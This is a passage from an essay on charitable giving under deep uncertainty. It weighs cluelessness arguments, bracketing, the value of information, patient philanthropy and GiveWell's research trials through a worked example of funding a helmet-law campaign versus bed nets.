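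Even if researchers proved that a donation for nets saves exactly one child, the first column of the table would be certain but the total would still range from –60 to 15. A donor who prefers direct service to advocacy because its results are well measured assumes that the measured effects represent the total. A donor who judges by total consequences has the same difficulty with nets as with helmet laws.

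Mogensen doesn't recommend giving to Make-A-Wish. He considers maximality plausible but not proven, and it appeals to him because it doesn't impose a preference that the evidence doesn't support. He concludes that nobody has a convincing theory of choice that supports effective altruists' usual priorities while giving serious weight to the long term and accounting for how little we know about it.

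### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks the problem affects practically every choice a donor makes. He emphasises what he calls unawareness. People can picture some possible futures, but too vaguely to say how good or bad each would be, and they haven't thought of others at all. His *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* (2026) restates the argument in three premises.

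According to the normative premise, a donor who prefers one action to another for the sake of everyone affected must have grounds to expect that an idealised version of himself or herself, able to add up all the consequences, would give the preferred action the higher expected value. The conceptual premise is that a donor whose picture of the consequences is vague enough has no such grounds, even with an exact number or a best guess. The empirical premise is that our picture of any two actions' consequences is that vague. It follows from these premises that nobody has an impartial reason, on balance, to prefer any action to any other.

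DiGiovanni's example is work on AI safety, which is beneficial on some reasonable estimates and harmful on others. He doesn't conclude that nothing matters, because people still have reasons to be honest or compassionate that don't depend on adding up the consequences for the whole universe.

In August, the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) invited readers of the movement's main discussion site to attack the argument. It drew 76 essays, according to *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred, 2026). The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton (a co-author of *Bracketing Cluelessness*) and DiGiovanni himself. They gave prizes to the best essays but withheld a further award of up to $50,000, and Aldred reports that their minds had "not been significantly changed". This is only weak evidence that the argument holds up, since all three had already published work that takes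 cluelessness seriously.

### Whether a donor must consider everything

Many people first respond to the normative premise by thinking that saving a child from malaria obviously does more good than granting a wish, so any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake, even if nobody can find it. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares worries about cluelessness to radical scepticism about whether the external world exists. Anyone who gave up every belief they couldn't prove to a sceptic would have almost no beliefs left.

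DiGiovanni replies that nobody can simply see which action has the better total consequences. A donor can see that a child is better off alive, but a claim about total consequences is only as reliable as the calculation behind it. This seems right, and it weakens the comparison with scepticism, because belief in the external world doesn't depend on a calculation that nobody has done. Still, the objection shows that most people's confidence in bed nets never came from a view about total consequences. They could keep that confidence if they admitted that it rests on something narrower.

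DiGiovanni added in September that the premise is less demanding than some critics had thought. A donor doesn't need to know what their idealised self would conclude. If the donor had exactly as much reason to expect a value of 10 as a value of –10, and the same held for every other number and its negative, they should expect a value of zero. He also doesn't deny that there are impartial reasons to give to good charities, only that anyone can show that they outweigh the reasons against.

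Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), which won first prize, makes a different objection to the argument. Suppose a donor has no idea whether some claim is true, so that any probability from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent is reasonable. One option saves 100 lives if the claim is true, another saves 100 lives if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Neither of the first two options is better than the third at every reasonable probability, so by DiGiovanni's premise the donor has no reason to prefer either of them to the third. Thornley finds this hard to believe, because at every probability at least one of the first two options saves 50 or more lives on average.

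The donor can also toss a coin, taking the first bet on heads and the second on tails. This saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of the claim, so it is better than saving one life. Even DiGiovanni should accept that the donor has reason to prefer it. More generally, if an option isn't the best at any reasonable probability, some random mixture of the other options is better at all of them. Thornley infers that donors can rule out many actions, and that they should choose one that is uniquely best on some reasonable view of the evidence.

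It is harder to say which real actions this rules out. Thornley suggested a test, though he has since conceded that it fails. It asks whether further thought could ever show that giving $5 to Make-A-Wish is better than giving either $4.99 or $5.01. If not, he argued, some mixture must be better than giving $5. A commenter pointed out that $5 might still tie with the nearby amounts for best. Thornley still doubts that any amount of reflection could show that giving $5 to Make-A-Wish is even the joint best use of money, but that is much harder to check.

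Clifton also doubts that the preference for tossing the coin is stable, because once the coin has landed, the donor holds one of the two bets and no longer has any reason to prefer it to saving one life. And he thinks that being best on one view of the evidence is weak support for an action that would be terrible on another. Thornley's argument probably refutes the claim that no action is ever preferable to any other, at least for a donor with a coin and options this simple. But it gives the helmet donor little help, because the nets and the campaign could each be the best option on some reasonable view.

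### Whether a best guess is good enough

Critics of the conceptual premise think a donor who can't calculate an action's total consequences should guess. Forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, so a careful guess about total consequences might also be slightly better than chance, which would be enough to base a choice on.

DiGiovanni replies that nobody has checked a guess about total consequences against the truth. People may also think of a biased sample of considerations, for instance because they notice the ones that interest them. The forecasters' record is some reason to trust such guesses and these problems are reasons not to, but he sees no non-arbitrary way to weigh them. Guessing at the weights would raise the same question of whether to trust the guess.

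Grilo, whose calculations about farmed animals and soil worms appeared earlier, commented that probabilities should always be exact and that the argument therefore isn't a concern. But those calculations show why DiGiovanni worries, since they implied that GiveWell's grants were harmful in 2024 and beneficial in 2025. A donor could act on the exact estimate each year, but a new discovery could still reverse the conclusion.

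In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second prize, Vinding (2026) accepts ranges of probabilities but objects to maximality's all-or-nothing verdicts. For example, an action might save a group of beings from a lifetime of torture and at worst would add a nanosecond to it. Because the worst case is slightly below zero, maximality treats doing nothing as equally permissible. If a little new evidence moved the worst case just above zero, the action would become compulsory. Vinding proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. As a simple example, he subtracts the midpoint of the second option's range from the midpoint of the first's, then divides by half the combined width of the two ranges. A result of 1 is full support for the first option, and –1 is full support for the second. An option that is better throughout the set of probabilities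 gets full support without any calculation.

For the helmet donor, suppose that the later effects of either option could be as bad as causing 10,000 deaths or as good as preventing 10,000. The campaign's range is then centred on 225 and the nets' on 200:

degree = (225 – 200) ÷ (10,000 + 10,000) ≈ 0.001

This favours the campaign, but only very slightly. In the malaria example, the method favours the wish donation to a degree of 0.76, because the malaria donation's range of –60 to 15 has a midpoint of –22.5, well below the wish donation's 6. Most people would consider that the wrong choice. Expressing the verdict as a degree doesn't restore the common-sense answer if the range is lopsided.

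DiGiovanni has a related complaint. He sees no reason to think the best case for most actions is further from zero than the worst case. If he is right, the midpoint is as arbitrary as any other guess. Vinding answers that vague limits would leave some close calls undecided, but many fewer than maximality does.

Another judge objected that Vinding's formula can reverse its ranking when the same background consequences are added to both options. In Vinding's own example, one option is worth 1, –1, –1 and –1 on four ways of reading the evidence, and another is worth 0, 0, 0 and –2. The midpoints are 0 and –1, so the first option ranks higher. Adding a background worth –1, –1, 1 and 1 on the same four readings changes the totals to 0, –2, 0 and 0 for the first option and –1, –1, 1 and –1 for the second. The midpoints are then –1 and 0, so the second option ranks higher, although the donor's choice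 makes the same difference as before. Vinding thinks this may be tolerable, and less bad than what maximality implies about torture. But it is a serious flaw for a donor, who would have to estimate the value of the whole world before comparing two grants.

### How vague is too vague

Even if some comparisons are too vague to make, there might be fewer of them than the empirical premise implies. A common reply is that the consequences nobody has thought of cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that a newly discovered consequence is also evidence about those still undiscovered, which removes the reason to expect them to cancel out. A commenter, Robi Rahman, called this great news, since a donor who knows which way the estimate is biased can correct it. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests corrections in several directions, and that not knowing which one is right doesn't mean no correction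 is needed.

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, describes the same situation differently. Someone who hears a new argument about animals often already knew all the relevant facts but hadn't put them together. West compares this to receiving the result of a calculation one hadn't yet performed. On this view, a donor's current estimate is a limited mind's provisional answer, and the chance of a later revision is no reason to stop using it. This describes learning well, but it leaves open DiGiovanni's question about the present estimate. A provisional answer is useful if it is closer to the truth than a random one, and nobody can check whether an estimate of total consequences meets that standard.

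In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) uses a story about a train to ask when the consequences of a choice become too vague to justify a preference. The first stop has a button that would certainly wipe out humanity, and nearly every passenger who thinks extinction would be bad agrees that nobody should press it. The choices at later stops are less clear. Preventing a nuclear first strike seems good, but people who survived one might take more care to avoid the next, much as small forest fires can prevent larger ones. Persuading the American government to spend more on non-proliferation could make rival governments suspicious. When the train reaches something a real person might do, such as trying to get the government to take nuclear risks more seriously, some passengers think that every preference became arbitrary long ago, though none of them can say at which stop.

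Under DiGiovanni's test, a comparison is too vague if it changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. He clarified in September that everyday decisions and total consequences differ in degree. People understand fairly well how a sandwich will affect their lunch and have plenty of experience with sandwiches, but they lack both understanding and experience of a law's long-run effects, and past estimates of such effects have often switched between positive and negative. He accepts that with far more evidence, some actions might become comparable.

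Buhler considers this the most promising place to attack the argument, because a single real choice with a clear answer would refute the claim that there are none. But the essay doesn't offer such a choice. The helmet donor doesn't need to settle the general claim, because a comparison of how two groups of survivors would affect the next thousand years clearly fails DiGiovanni's test.

### Setting aside what cannot be compared

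DiGiovanni suggests that people fall back on other moral reasons. But a judge points out in the EA Forum's *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026) that any plausible morality has to count consequences to some extent, since it should tell a rescuer to save two drowning children rather than one. DiGiovanni's suggestion therefore needs an explanation of why those consequences count when the unforeseeable ones don't.

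Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, which means deciding by the consequences one can compare and setting aside the others. In the malaria example, the donor can tell that the malaria donation is better for the child at risk and that the wish donation is better for the sick child. The donor can't tell which is better for future generations, so sets them aside. That leaves 10 against 1 in favor of the malaria donation. Kollin and colleagues offer bracketing as a rival account of what a donor ought to do, not as an easier way to find the highest expected value.

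Under bracketing, a donor must count people living 500 years from now if the donor can tell that an action will help them, but must leave out even the neighbours next year if its effect on them is unclear. The distant future is usually harder to judge, so Kollin and colleagues think that bracketing favours helping people soon over trying to shape the long run. They cite the risk that attempts to shape the long run will backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals, for example, could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

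A donor can do the sorting in two ways. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers each affected person separately, drops everyone for whom the better option is unclear, and adds up the results for the rest. In top-down bracketing, the donor finds the largest groups whose combined results can be compared, and chooses an option if it is better for all of those groups. In the malaria case, both methods lead the donor to drop future generations and choose the nets.

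Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can disagree when people's fortunes are linked. Suppose option A gives Maya one unit of good and gives ten to either Ben or Carl, depending on an event whose probability is unknown. Option B gives Maya nothing and gives 20 to whichever man A would have left out. Nobody can say which option is better for Ben or which is better for Carl, so bottom-up bracketing ignores both men and chooses A because it is better for Maya. But B always produces 20 units in total, while A produces only 11. Top-down bracketing chooses B because the totals for all three people can be compared, even though the results for Ben and Carl individually can't. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

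The other essay that shared second prize defends the bottom-up version, arguing that moral reasons come from individuals and that only Maya has a clear complaint about either option. One judge said this argument had moved him towards the bottom-up view. Still, a donor who chose A would be certain to do nine units less good in order to give Maya one, which is a lot to give up for a principle about where moral reasons come from.

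### Going round in circles

Both versions of bracketing can rank three options in a circle, as in this example from Kollin and colleagues, with names added. The probability of the event is again completely unknown.

| | Maya | Ben, if the event happens | Ben, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Option B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Option C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Between A and B, the better option for Ben depends on the event, so the donor disregards his outcome and chooses A because it is better for Maya. The donor chooses B over C for the same reasons. Between C and A, Ben does better under C whatever the event, by eight or ten units. That outweighs Maya's loss of two, so the donor chooses C. The donor therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

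This seems to leave the donor open to exploitation. Suppose the donor has A and is offered a slightly worse version of A in exchange. If the donor refuses, the next offer is to swap A for B, and if the donor refuses that too, the last offer is to swap A for C. A donor who reasons backwards will see that they would choose C over A at the last step. The middle step is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would choose B. That makes the first step a choice between the worse version of A and B, so they choose the worse version of A, even though they could have kept the original by refusing every offer.

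Kollin and colleagues answer that the donor should compare whole plans before starting. The donor first discards every plan that leads to a clearly worse total than another available plan. C is clearly better in total than either version of A, so only the plans that end in B or C survive. The donor then uses bracketing to choose B over C, and so never ends up with the worse version of A. If all three options are available at once, the donor may choose any of them, because the rule excludes an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. Critics object that "better than" can't be circular, and Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing ranks what to choose and need not rank what is better.

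The reply stops the exploitation, but the resulting rule is harder to follow and sometimes overrides bracketing's verdicts on pairs of options. Kollin and colleagues aren't sure it is the best rule. They also suspect it handles research badly, since it may not require a donor to gather information that would make more of the consequences comparable.

A deeper problem is whom to count. Greaves's road crossing example implies that almost any donation changes who is born. Some future people will exist only if the donor funds nets and others only if the donor funds wishes, so each donation may be clearly good for some of them and bad for others. For this reason, one judge expects the versions of bracketing with the best moral justification to give no guidance. Kollin and colleagues suggest counting regions of space and time instead. A donor who can't tell which donation would be better for whoever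 lives in a given region in 2500 can then set that region aside. Counting regions gives the answers they want, but regions, unlike people, have no interests, so it is unclear why a donor should care which donation is better for a region.

### What each view implies for the helmet donor

| View | What the donor may do with the $1 million |
|---|---|
| Unknown effects cancel in expectation | Fund the campaign, by 225 to 200 |
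| Make a best guess about everything | Fund whichever is ahead after guessing at effects on population, politics and animals |
| Maximality, applied to all consequences | Fund either, or Make-A-Wish |
| DiGiovanni's argument | Decide on other moral grounds, such as fairness to the riders |
| Thornley's rule | Fund either, if each is the best option on some reasonable view |
| Vinding's degrees, with symmetrical later effects | Fund the campaign, by a tiny margin |
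| Bracketing, with a 9 per cent chance of success | Fund the campaign, by 225 to 200 |
| Bracketing, with a range of chances | Fund either, but don't do nothing |

The last row uses the previous section's range for the campaign, from 113 to 338 deaths prevented. The campaign is clearly better for the riders and the nets are clearly better for the children, but the donor can't tell which is better for the two groups combined. Neither version of bracketing then ranks the campaign against the nets, even with the far future set aside. Under both versions, the donor can still conclude that either option is better than leaving the money in the bank, which isn't possible under maximality once all the consequences are included.

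A donor who uses bracketing must still count knock-on effects they can estimate, even indirect or unwelcome ones. If the donor can estimate the risk of a backlash, for example, that risk counts, and a 2 per cent risk of a three-year delay is still enough to put the nets ahead. Effects on farmed animals count as well. Suppose a donor is confident that saving people means more chickens in cages, but has no idea how to weigh chickens against people. One group then clearly gains from the donation and another clearly loses, so the donor can't use bracketing to decide whether to fund either option.

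A donor who accepts bracketing and can rule out such conflicts no longer has to consider effects in the distant future. The donor still needs to know how likely this legislature is to pass this bill, but could pay someone to investigate that, unlike the distant effects.

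## Deciding whether to wait for more evidence

The helmet donor's third option is to spend $100,000 on a study and then decide where to put the remaining $900,000. Whether the study is worth its cost depends on the value of information, which is how much the donor can expect the results to improve the decision. That value can be zero even for a very unsure donor, because a study helps only if some possible result would change the donor's choice.

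GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* gives the example of someone who plans to buy a coffee near the office every day for a year. If there are five shops nearby, it makes sense to try them all at the start. Someone visiting for a weekend shouldn't bother, because they would have few coffees left to buy after finding the best shop. A disappointing finding can be as useful as an encouraging one, because it frees money for something better.

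### What the helmet-law study is worth

The corrected estimate of 225 deaths prevented averages two equally likely cases: 450 if the law is winnable and none if it isn't. Suppose researchers could find out for certain which is true. The donor would then fund the campaign if the law is winnable and bed nets if it isn't, with nine-tenths of the original money:

campaign, if winnable = 0.9 × 450 = 405

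bed nets, if not = 0.9 × 200 = 180

average = 0.5 × 405 + 0.5 × 180 ≈ 293 deaths prevented

That is 68 more than the donor can expect from funding the campaign immediately. The whole gain comes from cases where the law isn't winnable and the donor would otherwise have wasted $1 million. At these odds, the donor could pay up to about $308,000 for a perfect study. This calculation assumes that $900,000 buys nine-tenths of the campaign's effect. If the campaigners need the full $1 million to last until the vote, the donor would have to find someone to replace the money spent on the study.

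Real researchers make mistakes. If they are right 80 per cent of the time, a campaign they call winnable prevents 0.8 × 405 = 324 deaths on average, and the expected result falls to 252 deaths prevented.

The political opening may also close while the donor waits, for instance if a sympathetic transport minister loses office. The donor would then buy nets with the remaining money. With a perfect study, each percentage point of this risk reduces the expected number of deaths prevented by about 1.1, so the study is not worth waiting for if the risk exceeds 60 per cent. With the less reliable study, the limit is 37.5 per cent.

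Waiting can reduce the campaign's benefit even if the opportunity to pass the law lasts. The campaign is expected to bring the law forward by five years. If the study delays the campaign by a year, and the date when the legislature would have acted without it stays the same, the campaign can bring the law forward by only four years.

| What the donor does | Deaths prevented on average | Highest acceptable risk that the opening closes |
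|---|---|---|
| Funds the campaign now | 225 | – |
| Buys a study that is always right | 293 | 60% |
| Buys a study that is right 80% of the time | 252 | 37.5% |
| Buys a study that is always right but uses up a year | 252 | 37.5% |
| Buys a study that is right 80% of the time and uses up a year | 220 | Not worthwhile at any risk |

The last row is the most worrying, because a year-long study that gives the right answer four times in five would be respectable for political research.

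The study's value also depends on what the donor believed beforehand. A perfect study is worth $100,000 if the donor's initial chance that the law is winnable is between about 9 and 80 per cent. The range of 25 to 75 per cent used earlier for a donor who can't settle on one probability lies inside those limits, so the study is better than either grant at every probability in it. Maximality, which permitted both grants, now requires the study. If the researchers are right only 80 per cent of the time, the limits narrow to about 26 and 62 per cent, and maximality permits all three options.

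The study is worthless to some donors because no finding about the legislature could change their choice. One example is the risk-averse donor who squares probabilities and counts only the deaths he or she prevents. Even in a winnable country, the campaign has only an 18 per cent chance of preventing 2,500 deaths. This donor scores that at 81 (0.18² × 2,500), compared with 200 for nets, and so should spend the whole $1 million on nets.

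### What waiting costs and gains

The most obvious harm from waiting is that people go without help. A bed net programme that starts a year late may still prevent 200 deaths, but it will be too late for the children who needed nets this year. Waiting also weakens campaign groups, because they can't keep lobbyists with only the promise of a grant, and lobbyists who leave take years of contacts with them.

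But waiting also lets the donor learn something and earn a return on the money. The return helps only if it exceeds the rise in the cost of doing good. GiveWell put the cost of saving a life with nets at about $4,500 in 2018 and at an average of $5,500 for 2022 to 2024, a rise of 22 per cent. A donor who had earned 5 per cent a year for five years would have had 28 per cent more money but could have saved only about 4 per cent more lives. This comparison is rough, because part of the rise may reflect changes in GiveWell's model.

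Waiting also lets a donor avoid an irreversible mistake. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this in 1974 with the example of a wild area that a developer wants to build on. If people will later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has extra value, because they can still build next year but can't restore the wilderness afterwards. This holds even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

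Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their example, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now earns the firm an expected profit of $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit is $773 in today's money. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

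The helmet donor resembles the firm, since the donor can't recover the $1 million if the law turns out to be unwinnable. A rushed campaign that ends in a lost vote might also make legislators unwilling to revisit the subject for years. But a firm that waits can nearly always build later, whereas a donor who waits may miss the only session in which the bill could pass. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours keeping the most choices open, which can mean acting quickly when a political opening may close.

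### Waiting for decades

The economist Philip Trammell thinks donors should consider waiting far longer, perhaps for centuries, and explains why in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). Invested at 5 per cent a year, $1,000 grows to more than $125,000 in a century and to about $17 million in two. Later donors will also know more, just as today's donors know about germs and bed nets and donors in 1820 did not. And it would be a coincidence if money could do more good now than at any other time.

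Trammell also thinks that most people undervalue the distant future. For example, a hundred-year lease on a piece of land costs about 90 per cent of the price of owning it, so a buyer can get all later use of the land for the remaining 10 per cent. In a later mathematical model, he finds that patient funders often do best by investing everything for a long time while impatient funders pay for present needs. The advantage is greatest for a patient funder with only a small share of the money in its field. He argued that patient donors should keep saving even during COVID-19, because most of the harm would come within a few years and governments were already willing to spend on it.

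The objections are mostly about whether the money would survive and still be useful. War or revolution could destroy the fund. Its trustees could start serving themselves, or they could faithfully follow mistaken wishes of the founder, such as the original rules of the Rhodes scholarships, which Wiblin and colleagues say limited them to white Christian men. People might also become so rich that they no longer need help.

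Even a small annual risk of losing the fund greatly reduces the expected return from waiting. At 5 per cent growth and with no risk of loss, money multiplies about 130 times in a century. With a 2 per cent chance each year of losing everything, the expected multiple falls to about 17, and with a chance of about 4.8 per cent the expected gain is zero. The cost of helping people will probably rise too. The case for waiting a century therefore depends on someone building an institution far more durable than most.

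The essay *two arguments against patient philanthropy* makes a different objection, which is that poor people could invest the money themselves. If a donor gave them $10 billion today through GiveDirectly and they invested it at 7 per cent a year, they would have $8.68 trillion in 2126, as much as the donor's own fund would have. If they would rather spend the money now, that is some evidence that it does more for them now. The argument works against a donor who is saving for those same people or their families. Trammell can answer that his fund would help whoever needs it most in 2126, and that those people have no say in what today's poor do with their money.

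Some funders now cite progress in AI as a reason to hurry. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that the organisation has shortened its investigations because AI may transform the world within a few years, and that staff approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. In global health, where AI is only a secondary reason to hurry, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly so that charities can hire and plan before the larger sums it expects to give later. It says these may never arrive, because they depend on the price of some very volatile assets.

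Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson make the opposite case in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They suggest that investors who take AI seriously could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times, and that philanthropists should spend most of it once AI can do much of the work. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that giving now creates more good things to fund in one to five years. The dispute is partly about whether money or capable organisations will be scarcer by then. The helmet donor is a small donor, and MacAskill and Davidson consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors.

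### Trials that came before large grants

GiveWell spends 10 to 20 per cent of its funding on research and evaluation, according to Brown, in *How does research affect philanthropy?*. Brown, who works there, gives a typical calculation for a $2 million study of a programme. If the results are good, GiveWell will move $10 million a year to the programme for ten years. Each dollar will then do 11 times as much good as giving cash, where it would otherwise have done 10 times as much. The chance of such a result is 30 per cent:

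$100 million × (11 – 10) × 0.30 = $30 million

So the study is worth as much as giving away $30 million in cash, or 15 times its cost. Discounting the later years brings this down to about 12 times, slightly better than the 10 times GiveWell could get by spending the $2 million on existing programmes. If the chance of a good result were below about 25 per cent, GiveWell should skip the study.

The improvement from 10 to 11 is small, so the study is worth its cost only because the use of $100 million depends on it. The study costs 2 per cent of that sum, whereas the helmet donor's study would cost 10 per cent of the budget. The helmet donor could get more value from the study by publishing the results, if other funders are considering helmet laws in similar countries.

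The most successful example is New Incentives, a charity that pays parents in northern Nigeria small sums for vaccinating their babies. GiveWell's *New Incentives — General Support (November 2017)* (2018) describes a $5.9 million grant to run the programme during a randomised trial. GiveWell estimated beforehand that if vaccination rates rose by 6 percentage points, the programme would be about three times as cost-effective as cash transfers and could compete with the top charities of the time. A 17-point rise would make it about 12 times as cost-effective as cash transfers and twice as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation. GiveWell also set aside about $635,000 to close the programme if the trial failed.

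Brown puts the cost of the trial at $4 million. It covered 167 clinics and, according to GiveWell's *New Incentives*, ran from August 2017 to February 2020. Waiting also cost money: GiveWell (2020) describes a further grant of up to $1.9 million, which kept the charity going while staff finished the trial and studied the results. The money for running the programme also paid for vaccinating children, so it wasn't purely a cost of getting evidence.

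Vaccination rates rose by 14 to 21 percentage points, depending on the vaccine. GiveWell then directed over $120 million to the charity, which expanded from reaching about 70,000 children in three states in 2020 to about 1.5 million in nine states in 2023. Rates also rose substantially during the trial in the clinics without payments, so comparing rates only before and after would have overstated the effect of the payments.

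Alex Cohen of GiveWell recalled that even after the trial, the estimate for the first large grant was around the funding bar, and that staff had wondered whether to make the grant. Researchers also couldn't have learned from a trial in 167 clinics that the cost per child would halve as the programme grew.

GiveWell removed No Lean Season from its list of top charities after a new trial. The programme gave poor farm workers in Bangladesh interest-free loans to travel for work in the hungry months before harvest. GiveWell had made it a top charity in November 2017 based on three trials, two of them positive. That autumn the programme offered loans to 158,155 households, up from 16,268 the year before, and researchers ran another trial. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* reports that this trial found no effect on migration. GiveWell then halved its estimate of the programme's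 cost-effectiveness. Brown says that GiveWell's share of the trial cost $250,000, and that without the trial GiveWell would probably have sent the programme $5 million a year.

Nobody established why the loans had stopped working. Staff may have offered them to people who would have travelled anyway, floods may have interfered, or the idea may not work on a large scale. Evidence Action, which ran the programme, tested it again in 2018. Migration rose by 12 percentage points, compared with 22 to 40 in earlier trials, but the charity had a falling-out with its local partner. Evidence Action's *Exited Programs* says that it is still unclear whether such loans are cost-effective. GiveWell had learned enough from the trial, since it needed to know only whether the next $5 million would do more good elsewhere.

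Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025) report that studies GiveWell funded have affected tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars in later grants. They work for GiveWell and chose the examples, and a fair accounting would also include the trials that changed nothing. Still, GiveWell is now buying more information. *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* counts 18 grants that GiveWell made in 2025 specifically to learn something, totalling about $39 million. One paid for a survey of how much iron-fortified flour people eat in six Indian cities, and the results helped GiveWell decide to renew its support for the charity involved.

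GiveWell sometimes funds a programme while it is still gathering evidence. It is funding pilots of a device that chlorinates water in the pipe, in countries including Somalia, Chad and Madagascar. The pilots last 12 to 18 months and run at the same time, so staff can compare several ways of running the programme in the time one pilot would take. GiveWell has also paid for some work on preventive malaria medicine in Uganda and Mozambique. But while it supports a trial in Malawi, it has been cautious about expanding in eastern and southern Africa, where resistance to one of the drugs is widespread.

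All of these are direct services, which researchers can test by offering them in some villages and not in others. A national helmet law would apply to the whole country, leaving no comparison group, so the helmet donor's study would have to rely on interviews and past votes.

### Questions that research can settle

A donor could investigate forever, so they need a way to choose what to look into. Gregory Lewis, who has written about deep uncertainty for other effective altruists, proposes asking how much further study would change each belief. No amount of study would show whether crossing the road a few seconds later leads to a better set of descendants, so Lewis would not investigate such effects. He thinks economic growth in poor countries is probably good for the distant future, but expects that his estimate would change if he studied the question for a week or a decade. He recommends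 more research when a changeable belief like this matters a great deal and research can improve it. He accuses effective altruists of putting great effort into easier questions, such as how many children bed nets save, while guessing at the ones that matter more.

One reader objected that this research is of no use to anyone who donates to bed nets. The reader argued that a donor who concluded that growth in poor countries mattered most should look for the best way to promote growth, which is very unlikely to be bed nets. This seems right about nets, but Lewis's method still works, because learning that growth matters most would change the donor's choice more than Lewis supposed.

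A bigger difficulty is that a belief can change without getting closer to the truth, as Grilo's estimates for farmed animals and soil worms may have done. Lewis argues that political forecasters improve as they learn more, but they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody can do that with predictions about the distant future. A donor should therefore ask whether anyone could ever find out that a study's conclusion was wrong.

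By that standard, the helmet donor has two good subjects for research. The first is legislators' support for the bill, which is uncertain now, and the vote will show whether the researchers judged it correctly. The second is how many riders would obey the law. The donor expects 50 per cent to comply, but at about 44 per cent the corrected estimate for the campaign would only match the one for the nets. Police in neighbouring countries may already have counted helmets, so this research could take only a few phone calls. The donor can learn much less from research about when the legislature would have acted without a campaign.

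### Learning by campaigning

Interviews may not reveal much about legislators either. Many won't have thought about helmets, and they can easily make a polite promise to an interviewer without meaning it. Campaigners learn more by asking legislators to do something that takes effort or political risk, such as sponsoring the bill, holding a hearing or supporting it in public. In Malawi, LEEP tested paint and showed officials the results. This was the main step in its campaign, and it was also how LEEP found out that the country's Bureau of Standards was willing to act.

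Askell (2017), in *The moral value of information*, makes the general point that projects which produce information may be worth more than they seem. The helmet donor could use this by giving the campaign $100,000 as a first grant and deciding about the rest after six months. If the law proves winnable, the first $100,000 will have paid for work that the campaign needed anyway, so the full $1 million goes towards it:

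0.5 × 450 + 0.5 × 180 = 315 deaths prevented

This compares with 293 for a separate study. If the results point the right way only 80 per cent of the time, the figure is 270 for a first grant and 252 for a study. A first grant beats funding the whole campaign at once if it points the right way more than 60 per cent of the time, while a study has to be right about 67 per cent of the time.

Small campaigns can give misleading results, though. If passing the law takes a large coalition, $100,000 may achieve nothing visible in a country where $1 million would have succeeded, and the donor would then abandon a good campaign. A first grant may also alert opponents before the campaign has the money to answer them. And the campaigners reporting the early results will want the other $900,000, so the donor should agree with them in advance which commitments from legislators would justify paying it.

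## Going ahead, checking results and stopping

A donor who funds a campaign in stages has to decide at each stage whether to continue. By then the donor knows the campaigners and has told other people about the grant, so it is hard to judge the results fairly. It helps to decide beforehand what results to expect and which ones would end the funding.

### What to fix before paying

Coefficient Giving may make a grant without strong evidence, but it wants a clear goal and outputs that staff can check. If staff aren't sure what success would look like, they don't fund the project. They also ask how much good it would do if it fully succeeded, and how much damage it would do if it were badly misguided.

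Open Philanthropy's staff began writing down numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) explains that whoever investigates a grant names an event, gives its probability and sets a date, and later marks the forecast true or false. For example, one investigator gave a 70 per cent chance that a group would have staff in at least two more European countries by January 2018.

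The helmet donor could write a similar plan before paying the first $100,000:

| When | What the donor checks | What the donor does if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| After six months | Has a legislator sponsored the bill? | Spends the other $900,000 on bed nets |
| After a year | Has a committee held a hearing? | Stops, unless the campaigners can name another route to a vote |
| After two years | Has the law passed? | Ends the grant |
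| A year after the law takes effect | Do roadside counts find half of riders wearing helmets? | Lowers the estimate of deaths prevented and asks why police aren't enforcing the law |

Suppose the first check, whether a sponsor comes forward, gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. If a sponsor does come forward, the chance that the law is winnable rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the campaign can be expected to prevent 360 deaths. If none does, the chance falls to 20 per cent and the campaign can be expected to prevent only 90 deaths, while spending $900,000 on nets would prevent 180. The donor can work this out in advance, when it is easier to agree to stop.

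### How accurate grant forecasts have been

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 forecasts and marked 743 of them true or false. Prieto found the forecasts reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events that staff called 60 per cent likely, for example, happened about 60 per cent of the time. The main exception was forecasts above 90 per cent, which came true only slightly more than half the time. There were only eight of those, so they are weak evidence of overconfidence.

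Calibration isn't the same as knowing much. Someone who gives every event a 50 per cent chance will be perfectly calibrated if half of the events happen, but those forecasts are no help in choosing between grants. The Brier score measures both qualities:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability – outcome)²

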